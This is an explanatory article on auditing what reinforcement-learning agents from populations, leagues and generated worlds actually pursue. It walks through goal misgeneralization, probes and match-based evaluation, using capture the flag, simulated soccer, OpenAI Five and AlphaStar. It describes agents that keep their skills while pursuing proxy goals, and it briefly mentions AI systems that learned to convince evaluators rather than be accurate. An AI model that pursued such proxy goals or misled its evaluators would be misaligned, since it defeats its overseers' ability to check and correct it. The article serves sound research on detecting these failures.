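# Auditing the goals of agents trained in leagues, populations and generated worlds

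## What is population and league training, and what does it mean to audit an agent's goal?

Population training and league training are machine learning methods in which many agents learn at the same time, mostly by playing games with and against one another. DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, used them to build programs that play the video games *Quake III Arena* and *StarCraft II* at or above the level of strong human players. Related methods replace the fixed game with a program that keeps generating new worlds, and sometimes new tasks, for the agents to practise on.

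Auditing such an agent's goal means finding out what it pursues, rather than how well it plays. With most trained agents, an auditor can start from the reward the designers used. With agents from a population or a league, the auditor often can't start there, because the reward may have changed during training or each agent may have had its own.

### Learning from reward

All of these methods rest on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward; one run from start to finish is an episode. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. In the systems at issue the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. A reward function scores states or actions, for instance +1 for reaching the exit of a maze.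 Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so quicker routes earn slightly higher returns. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. In the maze, a good estimate rises as the agent nears the exit. Training adjusts the weights so that actions with high returns become more likely.

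Training uses reward to change the policy's weights. Once training stops, the policy can go on turning observations into actions without anyone computing a reward. An agent's goal can differ from its reward because no step of training writes the reward function into the network.

### Training against copies, leagues and populations

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to learn chess and Go. The opponent improves along with the learner, so nobody has to supply stronger opponents. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the simplest version can cycle through the same strategies when a game has no clear ranking of them. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that faces only its latest self may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again.

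Keeping old opponents in the pool helps. Zhang and colleagues work through an example in rock-paper-scissors, where the pool starts with a player who always chooses rock. The best reply is paper, so paper joins the pool. The best mix of rock and paper is to always play paper, so scissors joins next. Once the pool has all three, the balanced strategy is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average.

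A league is a large, growing pool of current and frozen past agents that train against each other in assigned roles. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* player. One common matchmaking rule makes each learner face harder opponents more often by giving each opponent a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the learner's chance of beating it. With p = 2, an opponent that the learner beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats three times in ten gets 0.49. Some members, called exploiters, train only to beat particular other members and need not play well in general. Two agents from the same league may therefore have trained for quite different purposes.

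Murphy uses "population-based training" (PBT) loosely, to mean training against a population of different policies. The term's exact meaning comes from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). It refers to a method in which many agents train at once and altered copies of strong ones replace weak ones.

1. **Train.** Each member learns for a while under its own settings, such as how large a change each update makes to the weights.
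2. **Compare.** The program measures every member on a selection criterion, such as average score or win rate.
3. **Copy.** A member that lags behind, and has trained long enough since its last change, gives up its own weights and settings and takes those of a stronger member.
4. **Alter.** The program changes the copied settings at random, either by nudging them or by drawing new ones.
5. **Train on.** The copy continues from the weights it has inherited, under the altered settings, until the next comparison.

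The selection criterion need not match the function that drives the training updates, though Jaderberg and colleagues advise that the two should be correlated. In their toy example, the true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when a and b are both zero, but members cannot train on it directly. Each trains on 1.2 − (h₀a² + h₁b²), where h₀ and h₁ are its settings. The two members start with a = b = 0.9. The one with settings (1, 0) shrinks only a, the one with (0, 1) shrinks only b, and left alone each stalls at a true score of about 0.4. If members can copy each other and alter their settings, a single line of descent can shrink a under one ancestor's settings and b under another's, so it can approach the best true score even if no ancestor trained on that score.

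The settings can include the reward itself. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag this way. Each agent learned from its own internal reward, while selection was based on winning.

Procedural generation varies the world instead of the opponents. A program uses random choices to build worlds or tasks, so training rarely repeats one. Murphy gives the example of a video game that creates a new level for every episode. Memorizing a route doesn't help there, so the agent has to learn skills that carry over between levels. In open-ended training, the tasks, opponents or measures of success keep changing as the agents improve. DeepMind's XLand, for example, varied both the task and the world.

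### What counts as a goal

Researchers in this field do not use "goal" to mean a feeling or a conscious wish. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour, and turns that view into a number. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who guesses its moves by tossing a coin gets an average log-probability (a standard score for predictions, where closer to zero is better) of −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse is after the cheese scores −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always reaches the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, but so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure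 captures only how well the cheese accounts for the movement.

An agent's goal, in this sense, is the objective that best explains and predicts what it does, including in new situations. Several objectives usually predict the same behaviour in familiar situations, so only new situations can distinguish them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that such a goal need not exist as a separate item inside the network.

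People can easily confuse a goal defined this way with the designers' intended goal, or with the reward function the designers wrote to capture that intention. When the reward function fails to capture the intended goal, the problem is called misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. Agents can also fail when the reward function is sound, and those failures are harder to predict.

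*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from mechanism. This is a strong objection to claims of having found a network's one true goal, but a weaker one to modest predictions that anyone can check, such as that a particular agent will head for the door when put in a particular room.

### Skilful failure and plain failure

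Suppose a robot in a simulated warehouse earns a reward of 1 for touching a blue crate, and the crate stands beside the exit in every training room. The designers then test two robots trained this way in a room where the crate is in the far corner, and neither earns any reward. One steers round the shelves, avoids a moving forklift and stops at the exit, nowhere near the crate. The other repeatedly walks into a wall.

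The robot at the wall shows a capability failure, because it no longer acts competently in the new room. The robot at the exit shows goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines as keeping one's capabilities in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. The paper's formal definition requires that the agent get low reward in the test and that some reward function explain its behaviour better than a fixed rule with no objective does. "Reach the exit" is a proxy goal, which means it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. The room with the moved crate is a distinguishing world, one where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

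Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, by which they mean that a little further training would bring out the intended behaviour. If the robot's network cannot pick out a crate in a dark corner, its walk to the exit is a capability failure, however competent it looks. An auditor therefore cannot always tell a capability failure from a goal failure by watching the agent, and may need to train it further to find out.

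A single agent can show both failures. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. They also swapped the guide for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. Because the agent followed this guide skilfully, it kept incurring penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

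An agent can also have weak skills and still use them fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. An agent that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1. The study concerns language models, but the distinction between what an agent can do and what it uses its abilities for applies to any agent.

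Training scores are a poor way to detect a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a world and the agent's return there. Without discounting, the exit-seeking robot has a regret of 0 in an ordinary room and 1 in the room with the moved crate. If one training room in a thousand has a moved crate, the robot's average regret is 0.001. Real training never finds the perfect policy, so a shortfall that small is too small to notice among the policy's ordinary imperfections.

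### What an audit looks at

An audit is therefore an attempt to find out what an agent pursues, using evidence beyond its training score. The term is used in research on language models, where *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Agents that play games can be audited too, though their developers may have called it something else.

Developers of game-playing agents have more match results than any other kind of evidence. These results come from tournaments against other agents, scripted programs or people, and they measure capability well. They are weaker evidence about goals, because an agent that aims to win can have the same record as one that aims at something that usually leads to winning.

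Hand-built test tasks address the question more directly. A researcher thinks of a proxy goal, builds a world that would reveal it, and keeps that world out of training. The room with the moved crate is such a task. Its weakness is that somebody had to suspect that the exit was the proxy goal before building it. Altered inputs are a smaller-scale test. The auditor changes one thing the agent observes, for example by painting the crate red or hiding the exit sign, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

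Searching for failures relies less on the auditor's imagination, because an algorithm or a hostile opponent, such as an exploiter, searches many worlds or strategies for cases where the agent does badly. The auditor still has to work out why the agent failed in each case, since it may lose a game because it has the wrong goal or because it lacks skill.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from inside the network. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as "the crate is on my left", from the network's internal activity. An auditor can also check which situations the value function rates highly. A theoretical reason to look inside is a proof by Bellot and colleagues, cited in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), that what can be inferred about an agent's goals from its behaviour is strictly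 limited when its internal picture of the world is inaccurate. For example, a robot that misjudges where the crate is can look as if it were avoiding crates. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The exit-seeking robot might encode the crate's position perfectly without using it.

### When there is no single reference

The warehouse audit was easy in one respect. The reward was always for touching the crate, which was what the designers wanted, so going to the exit was clearly a mistake.

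Suppose the robot came from a population. Its internal reward gave points for crates and, after several rounds of copying and alteration, also for reaching exits. The selection criterion was deliveries per hour, and the designers wanted a robot that fetches crates. The robot goes to the exit. It may be doing just what its internal reward trained it to do. Whether it fails by the selection criterion depends on whether exits helped deliveries, but it does fail to do what the designers intended. A league raises a similar problem, because an exploiter that loses to most opponents may still be serving its purpose. When each episode draws a new task, the goal an agent should be judged against changes from one episode to the next.

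An experiment by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, is evidence against using only an agent's most recent reward as the reference for an audit. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and then trained 96 copies further, each on a second-stage object. Afterwards they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents were still attracted to colours and shapes that had been rewarded only in the first stage. The experiment used toy mazes and changed the reward only once. An agent from a population can descend from many ancestors, each with a slightly different reward, so its final reward is likely to be no better a guide to its goal. Before counting any behaviour as a failure, the auditor has to decide whether to judge it by the internal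 reward, the selection criterion or the designers' intention.

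## What do agents pursue when their reward is rewritten during training?

DeepMind's capture-the-flag study (Jaderberg et al., released in 2018 and published in *Science* in 2019) is a well-documented case of agents whose reward changed while they were learning. A program randomly altered the reward functions of its 30 agents and kept the alterations of agents that won, so nobody chose the final reward functions.

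In capture the flag, a player scores by taking the opposing team's flag and carrying it back to their own base while their team's flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents trained in two-against-two matches on procedurally generated maps, and each one saw the game from its own viewpoint and acted independently.

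### Two objectives, one inside the other

A win or a loss comes once per match, after each player has taken 4,500 actions, and that is too rarely to learn from. When the researchers rewarded an agent only for match results, it learned nothing. They therefore used 13 kinds of event for which the game registers points, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate score. Each agent p had its own look-up table, wₚ, with one reward value per event. Training then had two objectives:

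J_inner = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ = wₚ(ρₜ)

J_outer = P(agent p's team wins, once p has trained on wₚ)

Here ρₜ is the event at step t, E is an average, and P is a probability, both taken over maps, teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's network to raise the inner objective. Population-based training adjusted the table, along with settings such as the learning rate, to raise the outer objective. Match results affected the weights directly only through the copying of whole networks.

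The two objectives also cover different time spans. With γ at 0.99 and 15 steps per second, an event ten seconds away counts for 22% of its table value, and an event a minute away counts for about 0.01%. The inner objective concerns the next few seconds of play, so a good table has to reward short-term results that together lead to a win after five minutes.

The researchers made the starting values positive for events that help the team and negative for events that hurt it, with random sizes between 0.1 and 10. From time to time, the program compared two agents and used their ratings to estimate how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. If the estimate passed a threshold of 70%, the weaker agent took over the stronger one's network, table and other settings. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down, and the agent played 1,000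 games before it could change again.

Changes to the reward were small and rare. If each entry changes independently, about half of all copies inherit all 13 values unchanged (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), and doubling a value takes about four upward changes in one line of descent (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Because these changes can't turn a penalty into a reward, no agent could end up being rewarded for letting its opponents score, however long training ran.

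The paper plots only three of the 13 evolved values, and only as relative sizes, so an auditor can't reconstruct any finished agent's reward from the plot. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. The game's default scoring gives 6 points for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging a flag carrier and 1 each for several lesser feats, with no penalties.

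Even the full table would not settle what an agent pursued, because the network had inherited the effects of many earlier versions of it. In *Capture the Flag*, a later account for the public, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that internal rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals", which conflates reward with goal.

Unlike most trained policies, these agents received their previous reward as an input, so they could respond to the table during play. An auditor could feed in false rewards and check whether the agents behaved differently, but the paper reports no such experiment.

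### What DeepMind's checks measured

The most elaborate check tested the agent's knowledge of the game. The researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 facts. For each fact, they trained an activation probe by logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units and converts it into a probability. They used 4.5 million game situations.

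A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random moment when the fact is true higher than a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. For "both flags are stray" (dropped away from their bases), the probe scored 91% on the population-trained agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play. Some single units tracked a fact by themselves, including one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag.

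As with any probe, this shows only that the information is in the network. One agent might escort a teammate who has the flag, while another might use the opportunity to tag opponents. Both need to know that the teammate has the flag, so a probe for that fact could score equally well on both and wouldn't distinguish their goals. At most, a probe can provide evidence against some goals. For example, an agent whose network held no information about its teammate could hardly pursue the teammate's success with any skill. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers need a causal test, in which they change the network's internal activity and observe the agent's behaviour.

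The researchers also described behaviour without deciding in advance which tactics to look for. They cut recorded games into two-second pieces and recorded 56 yes/no features at every step, such as whether the agent was in its own base. A neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a clustering program sorted the pieces into 32 groups. Some groups matched familiar tactics, such as guarding the home base, following a teammate, or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly vanished. Guarding the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for captures by the opposing team grew.

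This is the study's best evidence linking a change in reward to a change in behaviour, but it is only a correlation. The opponents were also improving, which could have made defence more useful under any reward table. Holding the table fixed while the opponents improved would have helped to separate the two explanations.

To look for weaknesses, DeepMind had two professional games testers play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. On one complicated map that the agents had never seen, the testers won consistently after six hours. They had studied the agents' usual routes, drawn maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as in training, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. Testers won 30% of games against later agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, about a human reaction time (Jaderberg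 et al., 2019).

The agents were clearly very skilled, and their habits on a fixed map were predictable. An agent's losses to people who knew its routes don't show that it was pursuing something other than winning, because the agents could not learn between matches, and a player who badly wants to win can still be predictable.

The researchers also ran a test of cooperation that bears more directly on goals. They removed the opponents and left two teammates to fetch flags. The capture-the-flag agents averaged 37 flags per match, against 14 for the game's scripted bots and 44 for agents trained on this task. One capture is enough to win without opponents, so an agent that cared only about winning would have no reason to fetch more, though no reason to stop either. The result fits "capture flags" at least as well as "win", which is unsurprising because the reward table rewards each capture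 and has no entry for winning.

### An invented example: two tables that win equally often

Suppose two capture-the-flag agents, A and B, have these internal rewards. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Event | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own team captures a flag | 4 | 4 |
| Agent tags an opponent | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opponents capture a flag | −8 | −4 |

In a close match, a minute of raiding brings on average 1 capture, 2 tags and 0.2 captures by the opponents. A minute of guarding the base brings 0.2 captures, 1 tag and 0.1 captures by the opponents. Ignoring discounting, A earns 4 + 1 − 1.6 = 3.4 per minute from raiding and 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5 from guarding. B earns 5.2 from raiding and 1.4 from guarding. Both agents learn to raid, and they win equally often.

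Now suppose the team leads by five flags with a minute left, and the opponents have fallen back to protect their own flag. Guarding produces no events, so it earns 0. Attacking the opponents' base produces, on average, 0.2 captures, 4 tags and 0.4 captures by the opponents. This earns A 0.8 + 2 − 3.2 = −0.4 and B 0.8 + 4 − 1.6 = 3.2, so A stays at home and B attacks. Neither choice is likely to lose a five-flag lead, so selection by win rate favors neither agent.

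The difference would matter if opponents fell back in the same way when they were only one flag behind. B's attacks would give away twice as many flags as they gained, and B could lose matches that A would win. An auditor who knew the tables could build this situation as a test, but would still need to run it, because a trained network might not do what its table rewards.

Win rates can stop distinguishing agents in practice too. In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained populations of eight agents to play the shooting game *Doom*. Against scripted opponents the agents soon won every match, so the researchers selected them by number of kills instead. When the agents played one another, in a set-up modelled on DeepMind's, the researchers selected them by wins again. Training randomly changed the rewards for events such as dying or picking up a new weapon, among other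 things, by a factor of 1.2. The best agent from this population then played 100 matches against the best one trained on scripted opponents, winning 78, losing 3 and tying 19. Petrenko and colleagues mention that diverse strategies emerged, but they give no evolved reward values and no test of what the agents were pursuing.

### Simulated soccer and a penalty that faded

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) examined more closely how reward and behaviour change together. They trained 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. Each agent's body was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

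The agents had four separate rewards: one for scoring, a penalty for conceding, one for moving towards the ball, and one for making the ball move towards the opponents' goal. Each reward j had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, so an agent learned to maximize

J = E[Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼrⱼ,₁ + γⱼ²rⱼ,₂ + …)]

With a separate discount for each reward, an agent can take account of a goal many seconds away while counting its speed towards the ball only over the next few moments. During training, the discounts for scoring, conceding and moving the ball forward evolved towards longer horizons, while the discount for moving towards the ball evolved towards a shorter one.

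An agent copied another's network if its expected win rate against that agent was below 47%. For each setting, including every reward weight and discount, it had an even chance of taking the other agent's value or keeping its own. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing randomly by about 20%. An agent could therefore start with a stronger agent's network and a mixture of two reward functions that the network might never have trained on. This makes it harder than in capture the flag to say which reward an agent should be judged by.

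The weight on moving towards the ball fell quickly relative to the other weights. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero early in training and grew again near the end. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the agents learned to score before they learned to defend.

Even when the penalty for conceding was near zero, the agents had a reason to defend. The first goal ended the match, so an agent that conceded lost its chance to earn the reward for scoring. Someone who read only the list of reward weights could miss this.

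Evolved reward weights can also change for reasons unrelated to their own effect. Liu and colleagues ran one experiment three times and found that some settings, such as the learning rate of the value function, changed in a similar way each time. They expected unimportant settings to change less consistently, because selection would depend on other things. Likewise, a reward weight may rise in a single run because it helps, or because it belongs to an agent that wins for some other reason.

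Match statistics show that the agents' average speed towards the ball rose quickly and then declined, as ball-chasing gave way to other play. Teammates crowded the ball at first, but later spent more time at least five metres apart. Passes of more than ten metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. None of the four rewards was for passing or spreading out. The decline in chasing fits the decline in its reward, but chasing may also have declined because agents that chased lost matches.

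The researchers next measured which parts of its observation an agent acts on. They took a moment from a match and recorded the policy's probability of choosing each action. They then replaced one part of the observation, such as the teammate's position, with each of ten valid alternatives in turn, keeping the rest fixed. For each alternative, they calculated how much the action probabilities changed using KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when nothing changes. In a simplified example, an agent kicks left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and moving the teammate reverses these probabilities. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83.

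The ball's position had the largest effect. The positions of the other players began to matter more after about 5 billion training steps, and for a time the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. The method worked only for agents without memory, whose actions depend on the current observation alone.

This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the agent's choices depend on where its teammate is. It does not show the purpose of those choices, since an agent that passes to its teammate and one that keeps out of its teammate's way would both react to the teammate's position.

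Some agents had a value function that estimated the return from each of the four rewards separately. In recordings of matches, the two movement rewards made up most of the expected return early on, and scoring and conceding dominated once one team had a clear advantage. This split is good evidence of what training was encouraging at each moment. It is weaker evidence of what the agent was pursuing, because the policy and the value function were separate networks with no shared weights, and a policy does not always act on everything the value function has learned.

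The last check was a hand-built test task in which one agent had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and a teammate waited on the left or right. The researchers ran 100 episodes of each arrangement, using two versions of the same agent, and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds.

| Training so far | Passes in the two arrangements | Interceptions in the two arrangements |
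|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion steps | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The younger agent always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate stood. The older one adjusted its play to the teammate's position, so its passes were not just lucky kicks upfield. The test shows that the agent gained a new skill and was willing to use it. But a pass here helps the agent score, avoid conceding and move the ball nearer the opponents' goal, so it might have passed for any of these reasons. Placing the free teammate behind the agent would help separate these reasons, since a pass would then keep the ball safe but move it away from the opponents' goal.

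### OpenAI Five: changing the reward by hand

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in April 2019, trained by self-play rather than in an evolving population. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes (characters) on a team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they built the reward function once, from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor adjustments. Besides winning, the function took account of events such as hero deaths and the collection of resources. They made larger changes to how heroes shared rewards and how far into the future rewards counted.

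A setting called team spirit controlled the sharing. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), it was a number between 0 and 1 that weighed a hero's own reward against the team's average. With team spirit τ, a hero receives

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. With team spirit (τ) at 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2. The designers started team spirit at 0.3, because agents learned faster early on when each hero received mostly its own reward, and raised it to 1 during training. They also lengthened the time horizon from 60 to 840 seconds, which increased the weight of a reward five minutes away from less than 1% of its value to about 70%.

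The designers also intervened when they disliked how the agents played. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the map's three lanes and fought whoever came along, which gave up the resources in the other two. The designers assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalized it for leaving them. A later comparison suggested that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

When people change a reward by hand, they can record what they changed and when, which is an advantage over an evolved reward. But earlier versions of the reward can matter as well as the final one. The agent preferred large group fights early in training and still relied heavily on them at the end, after its reward had come to give more weight to long-term and shared outcomes. Early habits can evidently survive later changes of reward, as in Brown and Young's maze experiment, although this habit may have lasted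 because it remained useful.

The order of the changes may have mattered too. OpenAI later trained a second agent, called Rerun, with all the final game features available from the start. One item, the Divine Rapier, caused its skill to keep declining, which had not happened in the original training. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original agent avoided this because it first encountered the item after team spirit had reached 1. Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, even though its team spirit reached only 0.8 and its horizon only 360 seconds. Evidently, an agent trained on a different reward can match or beat another agent's record.

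An accident showed even more clearly that an agent can win more often without earning more reward. Early on, the designers varied team spirit at random from game to game and gave the network an input for its current value. They soon dropped the idea, but 128 numbers for that input remained in the network. While tracking down a fault, a team member found that setting them all to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version but collected about the same reward. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had missed the improvement, since training optimizes reward rather than win rate.

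When a hero attacks a tower, an observer often can't tell whether the agent plans to destroy the tower or is just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The researchers therefore trained small networks to predict, from the main network's internal state, whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In one game against the world champions, the predicted probability for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower and dropped to zero when opposing heroes chased them away.

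These predictions concern what the agent is about to do, so they are closer to its plans than most of the facts in DeepMind's probes. But knowing an agent's plan does not establish its goal, because a hero that attacks towers for the reward they bring could produce the same prediction as one that attacks them to win the game.

### Rewards that evolved towards altruism

In capture the flag and soccer, selection depended on which team won. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) based selection on the earnings of one player or of a whole group. They trained 50 agents, five at a time, on two games in which selfish play hurts everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where players have left enough others nearby.

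Each agent's reward was the sum of what it earned in the game and an extra amount from a small reward network:

u(f) = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f lists how much each player has earned recently, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b and v are numbers that evolve. The agent's extra reward could thus rise or fall as other players earn more, without anyone deciding which.

Agents without a reward network earned nothing in Cleanup and about 400 apples as a group in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible. When each agent had its own reward network, selected by that agent's own earnings, and the program chose co-players at random, the networks made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. In a third version, all five players in an episode shared a reward network, and the program selected networks by the group's total earnings. These groups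 did about as well as agents with a hand-designed reward for fairness. Individual reward networks also worked well when the program matched cooperative agents with one another.

The criterion for selecting reward networks therefore had a large effect on which rewards evolved. It did not determine the agents' goals by itself, because even in the successful shared version the program still selected policy networks by individual earnings. An auditor would expect selfish agents if they knew only the criterion for policy networks, but cooperative ones if they knew only the criterion for reward networks.

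Wang and colleagues also examined the evolved reward networks, an analysis DeepMind did not publish for capture the flag. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in v was close to zero, which the researchers interpret to mean that it was enough for agents to find other players' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large but had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to guard against others taking too many apples. The weights in W took arbitrary positive values, so not every number in an evolved reward is meaningful.

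It is harder to tell whether the agents themselves were altruistic. The researchers measured the group's earnings, how equally players shared them, how often players punished one another, and, in Harvest, how long the apples lasted. They took all these measurements in the training games, where cleaning the water eventually produces apples for the cleaner too. An agent that pursues other players' earnings would clean, but so would one that has learned that clean water leads to apples it can eat. A better test would be to place the agent beside water that feeds only an orchard it cannot reach and see whether it still cleans.

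## What do match results and hostile opponents reveal about a league-trained agent?

A win rate depends on the opponents as well as the agent, so it can change when the agent stays the same. For example, a rock-paper-scissors population might have six players who always choose scissors, two who always choose rock and two who always choose paper. A rock player who meets the other nine wins six games, loses two and draws one. If six players chose paper and two chose scissors instead, the same rock player would win two and lose six.

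The members of a population can't all raise their win rates against each other at once, because each win for one member is a loss for another. Their average win rate stays at 50%, counting a draw as half a win, whether or not they are improving.

### Ratings, cycles and copies

The usual remedy is a rating. The Elo system, devised for chess, gives each player i a number rᵢ and predicts

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

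In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Elo ratings place all players on one line, so they imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Games in which this fails, such as rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive. Always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors get equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of these strategies, although the same one always wins.

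*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network beat one that used its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Copies also distort ratings, since an agent's Elo rises if the tournament includes many copies of an opponent it beats. This matters in population-based training, where ratings may determine which networks survive.

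Liu and colleagues ran into these problems when they needed opponents to test their soccer agents against. They played a million matches among ten teams from earlier training runs. Team A avoided defeat by B in 59.7% of games, B avoided defeat by C in 71.1%, and C avoided defeat by A in 65.3%. Elo ranked B first with 1,084 points, C second with 1,069 and A fifth with 1,016, which implied that B would beat A 62% of the time. Because the percentages include draws, A beat B more often than it lost to B only if fewer than about 19% of their games were drawn.

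The researchers therefore used Nash averaging, a method that Balduzzi and colleagues had designed for such cases. It works in three steps.

1. Convert each win probability pᵢⱼ into log-odds, aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)). An even match gives 0, and a 99% win rate gives 4.6.
2. Imagine two managers who each choose a mixture of agents, knowing that the better mixture on average wins. Find the mixture p* that no other mixture can beat. If there are several, take the most evenly spread.
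3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ pⱼ*.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The unbeatable mixture gives each agent a weight of 1/3, and each agent scores 0 against it. If a second copy of C is added, a plain average of log-odds gives B +1.15 and A −1.15, as if B had become the best player. Nash averaging gives each copy of C a weight of 1/6, so all the scores stay at 0.

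The method gave weight to only three of the ten soccer teams, A, B and C, which became the panel for judging later agents. Results against the panel again differed from the Elo ratings. The agent with a separate discount factor for each reward had the highest Elo among the newly trained agents, but another version eventually did better against the panel. Liu and colleagues conclude that the new agents were less varied opponents than the panel.

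A small change in the results can abruptly change the unbeatable mixture that Nash averaging finds. When researchers use the method to compare agents across many tasks, the comparison may depend on only a few of them, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out.

The method treats two agents with identical results against everyone as copies of each other. This is its main virtue, but a limitation in an audit of goals. The two invented capture-the-flag agents won equally often under different rewards, so the method could count them as one.

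### AlphaStar's league

In the war game *StarCraft II*, each player gathers resources, builds a base, raises an army and has to send out scouts to see what the opponent is building. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it. The agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then trained in a league for 44 days, four for each of the game's three races (playable sides). Frozen copies saved during training brought the league to almost 900 players.

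| Role | Opponents in training | Return to the human-imitating starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents in 35% of games, all past players in 50%, and past main exploiters or players it can no longer beat in up to 15% | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with some games against their earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of the time | Whenever a copy of it joins the league |
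| League exploiter (6) | All past players | A 25% chance whenever a copy of it joins the league |

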